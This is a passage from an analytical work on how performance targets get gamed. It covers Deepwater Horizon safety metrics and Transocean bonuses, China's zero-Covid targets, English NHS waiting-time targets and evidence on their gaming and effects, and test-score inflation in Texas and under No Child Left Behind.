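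Hopkins writes in *Management walks arounds* that the managers arrived about seven hours before the blowout. While they toured the rig and talked about safety, there were several signs that the well was not under control. Hopkins argues that they meant well but, like many visiting executives, took safety to mean preventing slips, trips and falls.

BP had changed its scorecards since Texas City, but not enough. Its 2009 report on the Gulf included leaks, fires and oil spills, but gave no figures for some of the most useful entries, such as overdue inspections and completed assessments of major risks. It also left out "kicks", in which oil or gas enters a well because the first barrier against it has failed. The Macondo well had a kick on 8 March 2010, and the BP manager in charge of the well later described the crew's response as very poor. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board suggests that crews'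 response times to kicks would be a good indicator of process safety. It admits that it chose its examples in hindsight, and nobody can know whether tracking response times would have prevented the blowout.

Seven months before the accident, Transocean's president, Steven Newman, complained to colleagues that the company's supposedly forward-looking indicators were "all just different incident metrics" and did nothing to prevent accidents.

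### Transocean's safety bonuses

In a document sent to shareholders in April 2011, Transocean described 2010 as "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". It based this on two measures, the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) and the total potential severity rate. For the second, Transocean scored each incident by how badly it could have hurt someone, from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a death, then divided the total by hours worked, as with the TRIR. Transocean's *Form 10-K/A* (2011) gives the figures for three years.

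| Year | TRIR | Potential severity rate | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.86 | 43.5 | 2 |
| 2009 | 0.77 | 41.5 | 4 |
| 2010 | 0.74 | 35.4 | 9 |

The 2008 severity rate uses the method the company adopted in 2009. The 2010 death count covers the nine Transocean employees among the 11 people killed on the rig.

Barr (2011), in *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, complained that these statistics ignored the deaths. By the company's definition, the TRIR should have included them, but they would have changed the rate very little. Transocean's staff worked 40.4 million hours in 2010, so a rate of 0.74 means about 150 recordable cases. A death counts as one case, the same as a cut that needs stitches. Without the nine deaths, the rate would have been about 0.70. The severity rate gives more weight to a death, at 30 points each. Even so, nine deaths would have made up less than 4 per cent of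 the year's 7,133 points.

Safety made up a quarter of the executives' bonus. The TRIR missed its target of 0.73 by about two injuries, which entitled the executives to 95 per cent of the full payment for that measure. The severity rate beat its target, which entitled them to 135 per cent. Together, the two results would have given them 115 per cent of the target safety bonus in a year when nine employees died in one accident. Newman, by then chief executive, recommended paying nothing for the TRIR, and the board's pay committee agreed but kept the severity payment. The executives therefore received 67 per cent of the target safety bonus and, because financial results were poor, 45 per cent of their whole target bonus. After a public outcry, they gave their safety bonuses for 2010 to the families of the dead. A year earlier, the committee had cancelled the whole bonus after four deaths in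 separate accidents.

The committee's power to overrule the formula was a useful safeguard, but it could work only after people had died. Neither measure gave executives a reason to check the equipment that was supposed to stop a blowout.

### Injuries that go unrecorded

A second weakness of injury rates is that the people judged by them help produce the figures. They have some influence over whether an injury is treated with first aid, which doesn't count, or with medical treatment, which does. Under OSHA's rules, a cut closed with stitches is recordable, but the same cut closed with adhesive strips is first aid.

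Texas City's business plan for 2005 warned that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". On the Deepwater Horizon, Transocean required each worker to hand in a daily card describing something safe or unsafe they had seen. Some workers told investigators they hesitated to write honest cards because a colleague might be disciplined or fired. Others said the daily quota produced trivial observations that buried the serious ones, and that safety meetings focused more on how many cards the crew had filled in than on what was on them.

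Research on other workplaces also suggests that many injuries go unrecorded. In *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace* (1999), Glenn Pransky and colleagues questioned workers at three industrial sites whose managers aimed for no reported injuries. Fewer than 5 per cent had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but 30 per cent said one had made them miss work or need lighter duties. Some didn't report because they feared reprisals, others because they thought pain was a normal part of the job. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office surveyed health practitioners who treat injured workers. More than a third said they had felt pressure to give inadequate treatment so that an injury would not have to be recorded.

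These studies show that injuries go unrecorded, but not how much of this is due to bonuses. When the same office reviewed the research on safety incentives in 2012, it found only two studies that had tested whether incentives affect reporting, and neither detected an effect. Several experts it interviewed still believed that rewards for low injury rates discourage reporting. That is plausible, especially where a whole team loses its prize if one person is injured, but there is little direct evidence for it.

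### Rewarding luck

Even an honestly reported injury rate varies a great deal by chance. Suppose a company has 500 full-time workers, its conditions never change, and it averages five recordable injuries a year, a TRIR of 1.0. If injuries occur independently, the company would have two or fewer (a TRIR of 0.4 or less) in about one year in eight, and eight or more (a TRIR of 1.6 or more) about as often.

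In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (2020), Matthew Hallowell and colleagues analysed 17 years of American data covering more than three trillion hours of work. They estimate that 96 to 98 per cent of the variation in a company's total recordable incident rate (TRIR) is random, and they found no discernible link between the rate and deaths. They conclude that companies that use TRIR to judge managers over short periods are mostly rewarding luck.

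Transocean was much larger than the imaginary company but had the same problem. With about 150 cases a year, chance alone would typically move the rate up or down by about 0.06. The improvement from 0.77 to 0.74 was only half that, yet even a difference of 0.01 counted in the bonus formula. Random variation matters less as the number of hours worked grows, so this doesn't imply that a large fall over several decades is due to chance.

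### Real improvements and new indicators

Over the long run, recorded injuries have fallen largely because work has become safer. OSHA reports that recordable injuries and illnesses fell from 10.9 per 100 American workers in 1972 to 2.8 in 2019. Deaths are much harder to hide, so they provide a rough check on the injury figures. They fell from about 38 a day in 1970 to 15 in 2019, while employment roughly doubled. The death rate therefore fell by about 80 per cent, slightly more than the rate of recorded injuries. Some of both declines came from the shift out of factory work and mining into safer service jobs. But if under-reporting had caused most of the fall in recorded injuries, deaths should not have fallen as steeply. Companies were right to try to reduce injuries, and the Baker panel gave BP credit for doing so.

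The best remedy for the blind spot at Texas City was therefore to add measures of process safety. The Board recommended this after the explosion, and in April 2010, the month of the blowout, the American Petroleum Institute published a standard for refineries and chemical plants. An international association of oil producers adopted a similar scheme for drilling and production in 2011. Both sort events into four tiers:

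- Tier 1 covers the most serious releases of material, such as one that kills someone or causes a large fire.
- Tier 2 covers smaller releases.
- Tier 3 covers occasions when a process goes beyond its limits and a safety system has to act, for example when a relief valve opens.
- Tier 4 covers the state of the safeguards themselves, including overdue inspections and training.

Events in the lower tiers are far more common than the disasters at the top, and managers can use them to spot trouble before anyone is hurt. If the managers at Texas City had tracked how often liquid in the tower rose above its limits, they would have seen the danger years earlier.

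These indicators can be gamed as well. Workers at Texas City habitually ticked off safety tasks without doing them properly, and had ticked off start-up steps they had not completed. A bonus for completed inspections could encourage more of this, and a bonus for few Tier 3 events could discourage people from reporting them. Major accidents are also so rare that it is hard to tell whether the new measures have prevented any, but they did not prevent a fire that killed two workers at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, in 2022. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) notes that the Board referred to Texas City again when it investigated that fire.

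### Zero infections as a target

The number of new Covid-19 infections was a much better measure of the danger it was supposed to track. In January 2020 the Chinese government sealed off Wuhan, the city of 11 million people where the first known outbreak began. By spring it had almost eliminated the virus within the country. For most of the next three years it tried to end every new outbreak through mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns, a policy it came to call "dynamic zero-Covid".

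Local officials, whose promotion had long depended partly on economic growth, could now lose their posts over a cluster of cases. In February 2020 the party replaced its leaders in Wuhan and the surrounding province of Hubei. Authorities disciplined dozens of officials after the Delta variant spread from Nanjing's airport in the summer of 2021, and 26 more in Xi'an that December. In March 2022 they dismissed the mayor of Jilin, a north-eastern city, during an outbreak.

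Zero-Covid saved a very large number of lives while it lasted. By early December 2022, mainland China had reported about 5,200 deaths from Covid-19. The United States, with less than a quarter of the population, had reported more than a million. At the American rate, China would have lost over four million people. China's official count was too low, particularly for Wuhan, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap.

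Outside Wuhan, the first lockdowns also brought no overall rise in deaths. Jiangmei Liu and colleagues compared death registrations for the first three months of 2020 with the same months of 2019, in *Excess mortality in Wuhan city and other parts of China during the three months of the covid-19 outbreak* (2021). In Wuhan the death rate was 56 per cent higher, mostly because of pneumonia, though deaths from other causes, such as cardiovascular disease and diabetes, also rose. In the rest of the country the death rate fell slightly, from 715 to 675 per 100,000 a year, partly because fewer people died of pneumonia and in traffic accidents. For most of 2020 and 2021, people outside the affected cities could live fairly normally, and China's economy grew in 2020 while most others shrank.

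### Harm outside the infection count

The Omicron variant, which arrived in 2022, spread so easily that officials could keep infections near zero only with much longer and more frequent lockdowns. Officials were likely to lose their posts if they let an outbreak grow but usually faced no consequences for closing a district unnecessarily, so local governments often went further than Beijing's rules required. In June 2022 the National Health Commission published a list of nine practices that local governments had to stop, including restricting travel from low-risk areas, but this did not remove their incentive to exceed the rules.

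Hospitals caused some of the resulting harm. On 1 January 2022, staff at a hospital in Xi'an turned away a woman who was eight months pregnant because her Covid test was no longer valid. She waited outside and lost the baby. In March, a nurse in Shanghai had an asthma attack while her own hospital's emergency department was closed for disinfection, and she died. The rules that kept these patients out were meant to prevent infections, and neither death would appear in the infection count.

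In September a bus taking people to quarantine from Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou province, crashed at night and killed 27 of them. Until then Guizhou had recorded only two Covid-19 deaths in the pandemic. Moving the passengers out of the city may well have helped Guiyang control its outbreak, and the policy led to the 27 deaths without anyone having to falsify a test result.

Some reporting was false, and in 2022 police in Beijing investigated several testing laboratories for producing unreliable results. A subtler problem was that cities often aimed for zero cases "at community level", meaning outside quarantine. Shanghai set itself this target in April 2022, during a lockdown that confined most of its 25 million people for about two months. Infected people already in quarantine did not count against the target, so officials had a reason to move an infected person's neighbours into quarantine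 before they tested positive. This could slow the virus, but it also improved the figure when the neighbours would not have infected anyone else. Many residents struggled to get food and medicine during the lockdown. Shanghai's output in the second quarter was 13.7 per cent lower than a year earlier, and national growth for 2022 was 3 per cent, against a target of about 5.5 per cent.

The most serious failure was probably the neglect of vaccination. In March 2022 only about half of Chinese people over 80 had received two doses, although they were the most likely to die if the virus spread. Vaccinating them would have done little to reduce that week's infections, while testing and quarantine did so at once. The delay also had other causes. Chinese regulators had at first been cautious about vaccinating the elderly, many families feared side effects, and the policy's success made the vaccine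 seem less urgent. But local leaders who assigned staff to mass testing had fewer people to persuade the elderly to get vaccinated, and nobody was dismissing those leaders for low vaccination rates.

The government had good reason to fear a sudden reopening. *Modeling transmission of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron in China* (2022) estimated that an uncontrolled wave starting that March would kill about 1.55 million people within six months. It also found that vaccinating the elderly and treating patients with antiviral drugs could prevent most of those deaths. When the government abandoned most restrictions in December 2022, after nationwide protests, many old people still lacked a booster. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (2023) estimated that 1.87 million more people than normal died in the next two months. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 0.7 to 4.4 million,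 because it relies on obituaries from three universities and on internet searches. Some of these people would have died however China reopened, but others might have lived if officials had used the zero-Covid period to vaccinate them.

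## Waiting-time targets in the English health service

Local officials in China could lose their posts over a cluster of infections. In the early 2000s the British government put hospital managers in England under similar pressure to shorten waiting times. Many managers gamed the targets, but waits also became much shorter, and researchers have unusually good evidence on how much of the improvement was real.

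Taxes pay for the National Health Service (NHS), which treats patients mostly free of charge. Anyone who needs a planned operation waits first to see a specialist and then to be admitted to hospital. In the late 1990s the second wait alone could last more than a year. Tony Blair's Labour Party made shorter waits one of its five pledges in the 1997 election.

### Targets and terror

In 2001 the Department of Health began to publish an annual rating, from zero to three stars, for each NHS trust. A trust is a local organisation that runs services such as hospitals or ambulances. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe how the rating combined about 50 measures, a few of them "key targets" and the rest part of a wider scorecard. By the middle of the decade the system covered about 600 organisations. The best-known targets concerned time:

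- No patient was to wait more than 18 months for admission to hospital by March 2001. The limit then fell in stages to six months by December 2005.
- Emergency departments had to admit, transfer or discharge 98 per cent of patients within four hours of arrival.
- Ambulances had to reach 75 per cent of "Category A" calls, meaning immediately life-threatening emergencies, within eight minutes.
- Family doctors had to see patients within 48 hours.

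Under the system that Bevan and Hood called "targets and terror", managers of poorly rated trusts faced public embarrassment and possible dismissal. Managers of successful trusts gained more independence and could keep some of their surpluses.

### The part and the whole

Bevan and Hood argue that managing by targets assumes both that the measured part of a service can stand for the whole, which they call synecdoche, and that gaming will stay rare.

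Waiting time is a fairly reliable measure of a hospital's performance, but a high death rate is only a reason to investigate, because the hospital may simply treat sicker patients. The NHS had no usable data on much of clinical quality, so a trust's star rating was a poor guide to its medical work. Bevan and Hood cite a study by Rowan and colleagues that found no relationship between hospitals' star ratings and the quality of their adult intensive care.

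The amount of gaming depends partly on people's motives, and Bevan and Hood distinguish four types of provider:

- "Saints" report their own failures without being asked. In 2000 the St George's trust in London drew attention to poor results in its heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the operations itself.
- "Honest triers" do not volunteer bad news but do not disguise it either. In the 1990s the Bristol Royal Infirmary made no attempt to conceal very high death rates among children who had heart surgery there.
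- "Reactive gamers" broadly share the government's aims but will game a target if they have a reason and an opportunity.
- "Rational maniacs" reject those aims and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. The example is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998 and seemed able to stop when he thought he was under suspicion.

No one would have lost a star for the failures at St George's and Bristol or for Shipman's murders, because the ratings did not cover deaths of that kind.

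Targets are fairly safe if most providers are saints or honest triers and stay that way. But an honest trier who misses a target, and sees a neighbouring trust rewarded for false figures, has a reason to start gaming too. When a trust reports that it has met a target, a government that does not know what type of provider it is dealing with cannot tell which of these has happened:

- The trust is performing well in everything, including what nobody measures.
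- It has met the target by letting unmeasured services deteriorate.
- It has met the target in a way that defeats the target's purpose.
- It has missed the target and concealed this by altering or reinterpreting the data.

### How trusts and doctors gamed the targets

Surgeries could easily meet the 48-hour target for family doctors, while defeating its purpose, by refusing to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead. Nobody with an appointment then waited longer than that, but patients could not book a visit for the following week. A voter raised this with Blair during the 2005 election campaign, apparently taking him by surprise.

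The Commission for Health Improvement, the regulator at the time, found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. In unaltered records, the number of responses falls gradually with each extra minute. The altered records had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had reclassified responses that took between eight and nine minutes.

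Trusts also had some freedom over which calls counted towards the target. The share they logged as Category A ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent, and differences between patients probably can't explain so wide a gap. Some patients in urgent need waited behind less serious cases that fell in the category. Critics alleged that some trusts had moved ambulance stations from the countryside to towns, where a crew can reach more people in eight minutes, and that rural patients waited longer as a result.

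*Performance measurement and the UK emergency ambulance service* (Wankhade, 2011) draws on 72 interviews and about 150 hours of observation at one large ambulance trust in northern England between 2006 and 2008. Managers there admitted sacrificing staff training when they needed crews to meet the eight-minute target. Wankhade also cites research suggesting that a faster response improves survival only if the crew arrives within about five minutes. If that is right, the target gave trusts a strong reason to turn nine-minute responses into eight-minute ones, even though this did patients little good. A study of one trust cannot establish how common the neglect of training was, but the two-task model predicts this diversion of effort.

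To meet the four-hour emergency target, some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time, which could leave no ambulance free for the next emergency. Some brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. Another target gave hospitals 12 hours to move patients from a trolley to a bed, and at least one trust responded by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds.

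Waiting lists for planned care could also be manipulated. In 2001 government auditors reported that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some junior staff had followed incorrect procedures, but other changes appeared deliberate. The following year, the Audit Commission made spot checks at 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three.

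The clearest harm occurred in an eye department at a large hospital. It met its target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Incident reports showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. The true number is probably higher.

In the studies that Bevan and Hood reviewed, the share of trusts that gamed the targets ranged from 7 to 33 per cent. Nobody knows the true figure, because much of the data came from the trusts themselves and no one audited it systematically. Ministers also benefited from good results, so they had little reason to check whether they were false, much like the Soviet party officials who protected the factories they supervised.

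### England compared with Scotland and Wales

Official figures improved sharply under the targets. The proportion of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004. In 1999–2000 some ambulance trusts reached only 40 per cent of Category A calls in time, but three years later even the worst reached nearly 70 per cent. Gaming could explain some of this improvement, and so could NHS spending, which was rising quickly.

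Comparing England with the rest of the United Kingdom can help separate the effect of the targets from that of extra spending. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland gained control of their own health services in 1999. All three then increased spending, as England did, but none adopted star ratings. In March 2003 almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than 12 months for admission, compared with 10 per cent of those on waiting lists in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

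*Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, a London School of Economics summary of Bevan's research, attributes the difference to how each government treated failure. English managers who missed targets could lose their jobs, while trusts elsewhere that missed them expected extra money. Bevan had worked on the star ratings at the regulator, so he was not a neutral observer, but he also did much to publicise the gaming.

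*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compares England and Scotland more rigorously, using records of individual admissions from 1997 to 2004. It takes the change in English waits after the targets began and subtracts the change in Scottish waits over the same period, which serves as an estimate of how English waits would have changed without the targets.

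On this measure, the targets shortened the average wait by 13 days. They shortened long waits much more, cutting 55 days from the 90th percentile, the wait that only one patient in ten exceeds. Short waits grew by about a day.

Much of this difference arose because waits in Scotland got longer. The estimates imply that the wait at the 90th percentile fell by about 21 days in England and rose by about 34 in Scotland. The result therefore depends on the assumption that English waits would also have lengthened without the targets. That is plausible because Wales and Northern Ireland followed the Scottish pattern, although English waits started out longer and so had more room to fall. A companion study, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), compared the proportions of patients waiting more than six, nine and 12 months.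 The results varied somewhat with the choice of data, but the targets reduced long waits in every version.

Planned admissions to English hospitals rose by 11 per cent relative to Scotland, so the hospitals did not shorten their waiting lists by treating fewer people. Emergency admissions and the average length of stay showed no effect. Deaths within 30 days of admission, including those from heart attacks, fell relative to Scotland. The targets for planned care probably did not cause that fall, because heart attack patients are emergencies and, within England, death rates were unrelated to how much pressure a hospital was under to meet its target.

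However, hospitals also took more people off their lists. Staff could suspend a patient who was not medically ready for treatment, or remove a patient entirely, and either way the patient stopped counting towards the target. When the share of patients about to exceed the limit rose by one percentage point, the average hospital admitted about 40 more patients in a quarter, removed 14 more and suspended eight more. About a third of the extra people who left the active list therefore did so without treatment, at least for the time being. Many of these decisions may have been correct. Propper and colleagues found no sign of harm, but they acknowledge that their measures of quality cover only people whom hospitals treated, so the measures would miss a patient who was wrongly removed from the list and never admitted.

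The devolved governments later introduced firmer targets. LSE's *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services* cites a review by the journalist Nicholas Timmins, who found that waits then fell in each country. This makes it less likely that something else about England explains the original difference.

### The four-hour target and deaths

Researchers cannot study the four-hour target in the same way, because every English emergency department came under it and no systematic data on waits exist from before it began. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) instead examined 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013. By then the government had relaxed the target from 98 to 95 per cent. A hospital that missed it in any week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who stayed too long, more than twice what it earned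 from an average visit.

Far more patients left just before four hours than at the times on either side. Gruber and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the numbers who left before three hours or after six hours and 40 minutes, to estimate how many would have left at each point in between without the target. They compared this estimate with the actual numbers and found that the target shortened the stays of affected patients by an average of 21 minutes, or 8 per cent. Patients who left within four hours only because of the target left 59 minutes sooner.

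The target's effect on deaths is harder to measure, because patients who stay longer tend to be sicker. If the target moves some of them into the group that leaves before four hours, that group's death rate will rise even if nobody's treatment has changed. Suppose 100 patients would have left between three and four hours without the target, and 2 per cent of them die within 30 days. The target adds 50 sicker patients, of whom 5 per cent would have died. The expected death rate for the combined group is 3 per cent. If the actual rate is 2.6 per cent, the target has reduced it by 0.4 percentage points.

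Those numbers are invented, but using the real data, Gruber and colleagues also estimated a fall of about 0.4 points, or 14 per cent of the expected rate. They calculate that the target saved 17,800 patients in 2012–13, where "saved" means surviving for at least 30 days. After a year the reduction was only 3 per cent, mainly because many more patients had died by then.

Doctors appear to have shortened some stays by gaming the target. It raised the probability of admission to a ward by 4.6 percentage points, or about 12 per cent. The additional admissions brought no measurable increase in procedures or in nights spent in hospital, which suggests that doctors admitted many of these patients only to meet the target. The additional admissions also raised what the government paid hospitals for inpatient care by about 5 per cent.

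The target seems to have saved lives through faster treatment rather than extra admissions. Deaths fell most among the seriously ill, whose stays the target had shortened most. When wards were crowded, hospitals made fewer extra admissions, but deaths fell by about as much. Deaths from strokes and lung disease fell, but deaths from cancer, where an hour makes little difference, did not.

The method relies on staff not selecting particular kinds of patient to hurry through. The patients they moved forward were similar in age to those who stayed beyond four hours and had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimated benefit too small. More importantly, the data begin when a patient enters the department, so the study cannot detect harm to people waiting in ambulances outside. The study also estimates only the effect of the deadline itself, not that of the extra staff and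 computer systems that hospitals acquired because of the target.

### Why gaming and improvement occurred together

A manager who is missing a target can both improve the service and falsify its figures. For example, an ambulance trust that reaches 60 of every 100 urgent calls within eight minutes might reorganise its shifts and reach 70, then alter the records of another five to report 75 and meet the target. Anyone who inspected the records would find fraud, but ten more patients in every 100 would be getting an ambulance in time.

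In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 per cent of patients left emergency departments within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in an independent survey said that they had. A gap this large suggests that the official figure was too high, even if some patients misremembered. However, the survey figure had risen from 69 per cent two years earlier, so patients did report a real improvement.

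The waiting targets also had an advantage over many of the indicators in earlier cases, because a shorter wait is part of what patients want. Soviet planners had no use for a ton of steel that no factory needed, but a patient in pain benefits from an earlier operation even if the hospital was only trying to avoid a bad rating. LSE's account of Bevan's research similarly recommends strong sanctions where a target directly measures something important, and warns against them in fields such as policing, where targets are only proxies.

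Propper and colleagues suggest other reasons why the targets for planned care did so little visible damage. Most staff agreed that long waits were a problem and may have worked harder to reduce them. The government announced the falling limits years in advance, which gave hospitals time to reorganise instead of relying on short-term fixes. Hospitals were also receiving more money, so they did not have to divert all the extra effort from other patients' care.

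### Mid Staffordshire

Critics of the targets often point to Stafford Hospital in the English Midlands, where many patients were neglected between 2005 and 2009. Some went without food, water or pain relief, or lay for hours in soiled bedding. In 2009 the regulator, the Healthcare Commission, reported that the emergency department had too few doctors and nurses. It also found that staff had moved patients to a poorly equipped assessment unit to avoid exceeding the four-hour waiting limit. Doctors had sometimes left seriously ill patients to treat people with minor complaints who were close to the limit.

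Robert Francis, a barrister, led two inquiries into the Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran the hospital. In his second report, published in 2013, he concluded that the trust failed partly because it focused on waiting targets, balanced budgets and foundation trust status at the expense of acceptable care. Foundation status gave a trust more independence from the government, but required it to show first that its finances were sound. In 2006–07 Mid Staffordshire cut more than 150 posts to save money. Francis also blamed managers who ignored complaints and regulators who failed to share what they knew. He accepted that well-designed targets could benefit patients if someone monitored them properly, and he did not call for an end to targets.

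Newspapers often reported that the neglect had killed between 400 and 1,200 people. That range came from comparing the hospital's death rate with the national average, which cannot show how many deaths better care would have prevented.

Every English hospital faced the four-hour limit, and very few failed as badly as Stafford, so the target alone cannot explain what happened there. It was probably much more dangerous combined with the staff cuts, because a department already short of nurses can speed up only by taking time from other patients. The scandal is also compatible with the fall in deaths that Gruber and colleagues found, since deaths can fall on average across 184 departments even if one of them does serious harm. Bevan and Hood had warned in 2006, three years before the regulator's report, that even a three-star trust could contain a "scandalously poor clinical service".

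### Targets and league tables in 2025 and 2026

The star ratings ended in 2005, but the main waiting targets remained, and the NHS now misses most of them. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E*, published in September 2026, records that emergency departments last met the 95 per cent standard in 2013–14. Performance fell to 70.8 per cent in 2022–23 and had risen only to 74.9 per cent by 2025–26. NHS England, which runs the service, has set an interim target of 85 per cent by 2028–29.

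The standard for planned care is that 92 per cent of patients should wait no more than 18 weeks for treatment. The Health Foundation's *Two years down, three to go* (2026) examines the government's pledge to restore this standard by July 2029. Kirby (2026), in *NHS likely to fall 'a long way short' of waiting times target*, reports that about 65 per cent of waits are now under 18 weeks. If recent trends continue, by 2029 the NHS will treat 92 per cent of patients within 35 weeks, about twice the promised time.

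Ambulance services no longer have the eight-minute target. Since 2017 their main standards have been average response times and limits for the slowest tenth of responses. Cutting a response from 20 minutes to 19 lowers the average as much as cutting one from nine to eight, so trusts have less reason to concentrate on cases close to a single cut-off.

In September 2025 NHS England also began publishing league tables that rank trusts on a combination of waiting times, quality of care and finances. Like the star ratings, they offer successful trusts more freedom and put public pressure on the rest. The Health Foundation's *Snakes and ladders* (2026) identifies five problems with the tables and concludes that they need a simpler and more consistent method to give a meaningful picture of performance.

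There is much less evidence about gaming of these targets than about gaming in the early 2000s, but trusts still have an obvious opportunity to game their waiting lists. In 2025 NHS England paid trusts to check their lists and remove people who no longer needed treatment. This can make the figures more accurate, because long lists contain duplicate entries and patients who have already been treated elsewhere. But a trust that gains from each removal has less reason to check that the patient no longer needs care, and the waiting-list totals do not show how many removals were mistakes.

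The four-hour target has another weakness now that a quarter of patients exceed it, because it gives hospitals no further reason to hurry once someone has waited four hours. Black (2022), in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, opposed NHS England's plan to abolish the target, arguing that waits much longer than four hours increase deaths among patients who need admission. That is a good argument for acting on long waits, but a four-hour limit protects these patients only while hospitals are close to meeting it. A trust far below 95 per cent can raise its score most easily by treating minor injuries quickly while sicker people wait for a bed.

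The National Audit Office found that NHS England has spent heavily on emergency care for only modest gains, and that major departments, which treat the sickest patients, need to improve most. It also found that the NHS has too little national data on whether patients get the right treatment at the right time after admission. Those patients have already left the emergency department, so the four-hour figure does not measure how long they then wait for a scan or a specialist.

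## Test scores as the measure of American schools

The No Child Left Behind Act, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002, required every American state to rate its public schools by their test results. Schools gamed these ratings much as English hospitals gamed their star ratings, but researchers can measure the gaming in schools better because samples of American pupils also take a national test that carries no rewards or penalties.

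Campbell warned in 1976 that achievement tests, though useful under normal teaching, would "lose their value as indicators of educational status" once scores became the goal.

### The share of pupils who pass

Texas, where Bush had been governor, was the model for the federal law. Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), describe how the state rated its high schools in the 1990s by the share of tenth-graders, aged about 16, who passed exams in reading, writing and mathematics. The state calculated this share separately for white, black, Hispanic and poor pupils, and the lowest figure for any sizeable group in any subject decided the whole school's rating. In 1995 a school needed 25 per cent to be rated "Acceptable" rather than "Low-Performing". The requirement then rose by five percentage points a year, to 50 per cent in 2000.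 A "Recognized" rating required 70 per cent at first and 80 per cent from 1998. Newspapers printed the ratings, principals believed that their jobs depended on them, and the state could close a Low-Performing school or replace its staff.

No Child Left Behind extended this approach to the whole country. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2010) summarises its main rules. States had to test reading and mathematics every year in grades 3 to 8 and at least once in high school, but each state chose its own test and pass mark. Each school had to make "adequate yearly progress" towards having every pupil proficient by 2014. Schools that received federal aid for poor pupils and kept falling short faced increasingly severe penalties, from having to let pupils transfer elsewhere to losing their staff.

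### Gains on two tests

Scores on the Texas state test rose so fast in the 1990s that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) checked the gains against the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). NAEP is a good audit measure. A national panel of experts decides what it covers, and each pupil answers only a sample of the questions, so it is hard to coach a class for it. It produces no scores for individual pupils or schools, so no teacher gains from a high result.

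Klein and colleagues expressed the gains on both tests in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pupils' scores are spread. Between 1994 and 1998, the reading scores of Texas fourth-graders, aged nine or ten, rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for others. If scores follow a normal distribution, a gain of 0.49 moves a pupil from the middle of the class of 1994 to about the 69th percentile, while a gain of 0.15 moves the pupil only to the 56th. NAEP reading scores rose by about as much nationwide, so the Texas ratings may have contributed little even to the smaller gain. Texas clearly outpaced the nation on NAEP only in fourth-grade mathematics, with gains of 0.25 to 0.43, and the gains on the state test were much larger in that subject too.

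Researchers use the term score inflation for gains on a high-stakes test that largely disappear when pupils take a different test of the same subject. In Texas, score inflation also gave a false picture of inequality. The gap between white and black pupils shrank substantially on the state test but grew slightly on NAEP. By 1998, the gap on the state test was about half the size of the gap on NAEP.

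Klein and colleagues could not establish the cause of the inflation, but thought narrow test preparation was plausible. Texas published its questions after each exam, and the next year's exam looked much the same, so practising particular types of question could raise scores without making anyone a better reader. Some schools hired outside contractors to help with this. Deming and colleagues also cite an analysis which found that the test's content became easier between 1995 and 1998. If so, some of the inflation would have come from the state rather than its teachers.

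In *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education*, Haney also compares results on the state's school-leaving exams with those on a college-readiness test. Between 1994 and 1997, more pupils passed the school-leaving exams, but the share passing all three parts of the college-readiness test fell from 65.2 to 43.3 per cent. This is weaker evidence than NAEP because the result depends on who takes the test. If more weak students had begun applying to college, the pass rate could have fallen even if schools were improving.

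Part of the original criticism did not hold up well. Klein and colleagues had also given three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders at 20 Texas schools. A school's average on the state test was almost unrelated to its average on the others, although they warned against drawing conclusions from so few schools. Lorence replied in *Texas TAAS Scores Revisited* with data on all eligible Texas pupils, whose scores on the state test correlated moderately to highly with their scores on a commercial one. That correlation is a good reason to trust the state test for ranking pupils, but it does not explain the difference in gains. If coaching added ten points to every pupil's score, the ranking would stay the same and the average would be ten points too high.

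### Pupils near the pass mark

Rating schools by their pass rate encourages them to concentrate on pupils just below the pass mark, which is known as the threshold effect. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, looked for this effect in Chicago, which introduced its own accountability reform in 1996 and came under the federal law in 2002. They compared pupils tested after each reform with pupils who had similar earlier scores but took the test before it. After both reforms, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably in the middle of the range but not among the weakest pupils. Neal and Schanzenbach also quote a press account of an instruction to "cross off the kids who would never pass", then those who would pass anyway, and to concentrate on the rest.

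The pattern resembles the spike in English ambulance response times at eight minutes, except that the pupils near the mark really did score higher. Findings from other research differ on how common it was. Dee and Jacob cite a study in Washington state, where the weakest and strongest pupils did worse when their school risked penalties, and another covering seven states, where the law raised scores on a low-stakes test, particularly for weaker pupils.

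### Altered answer sheets

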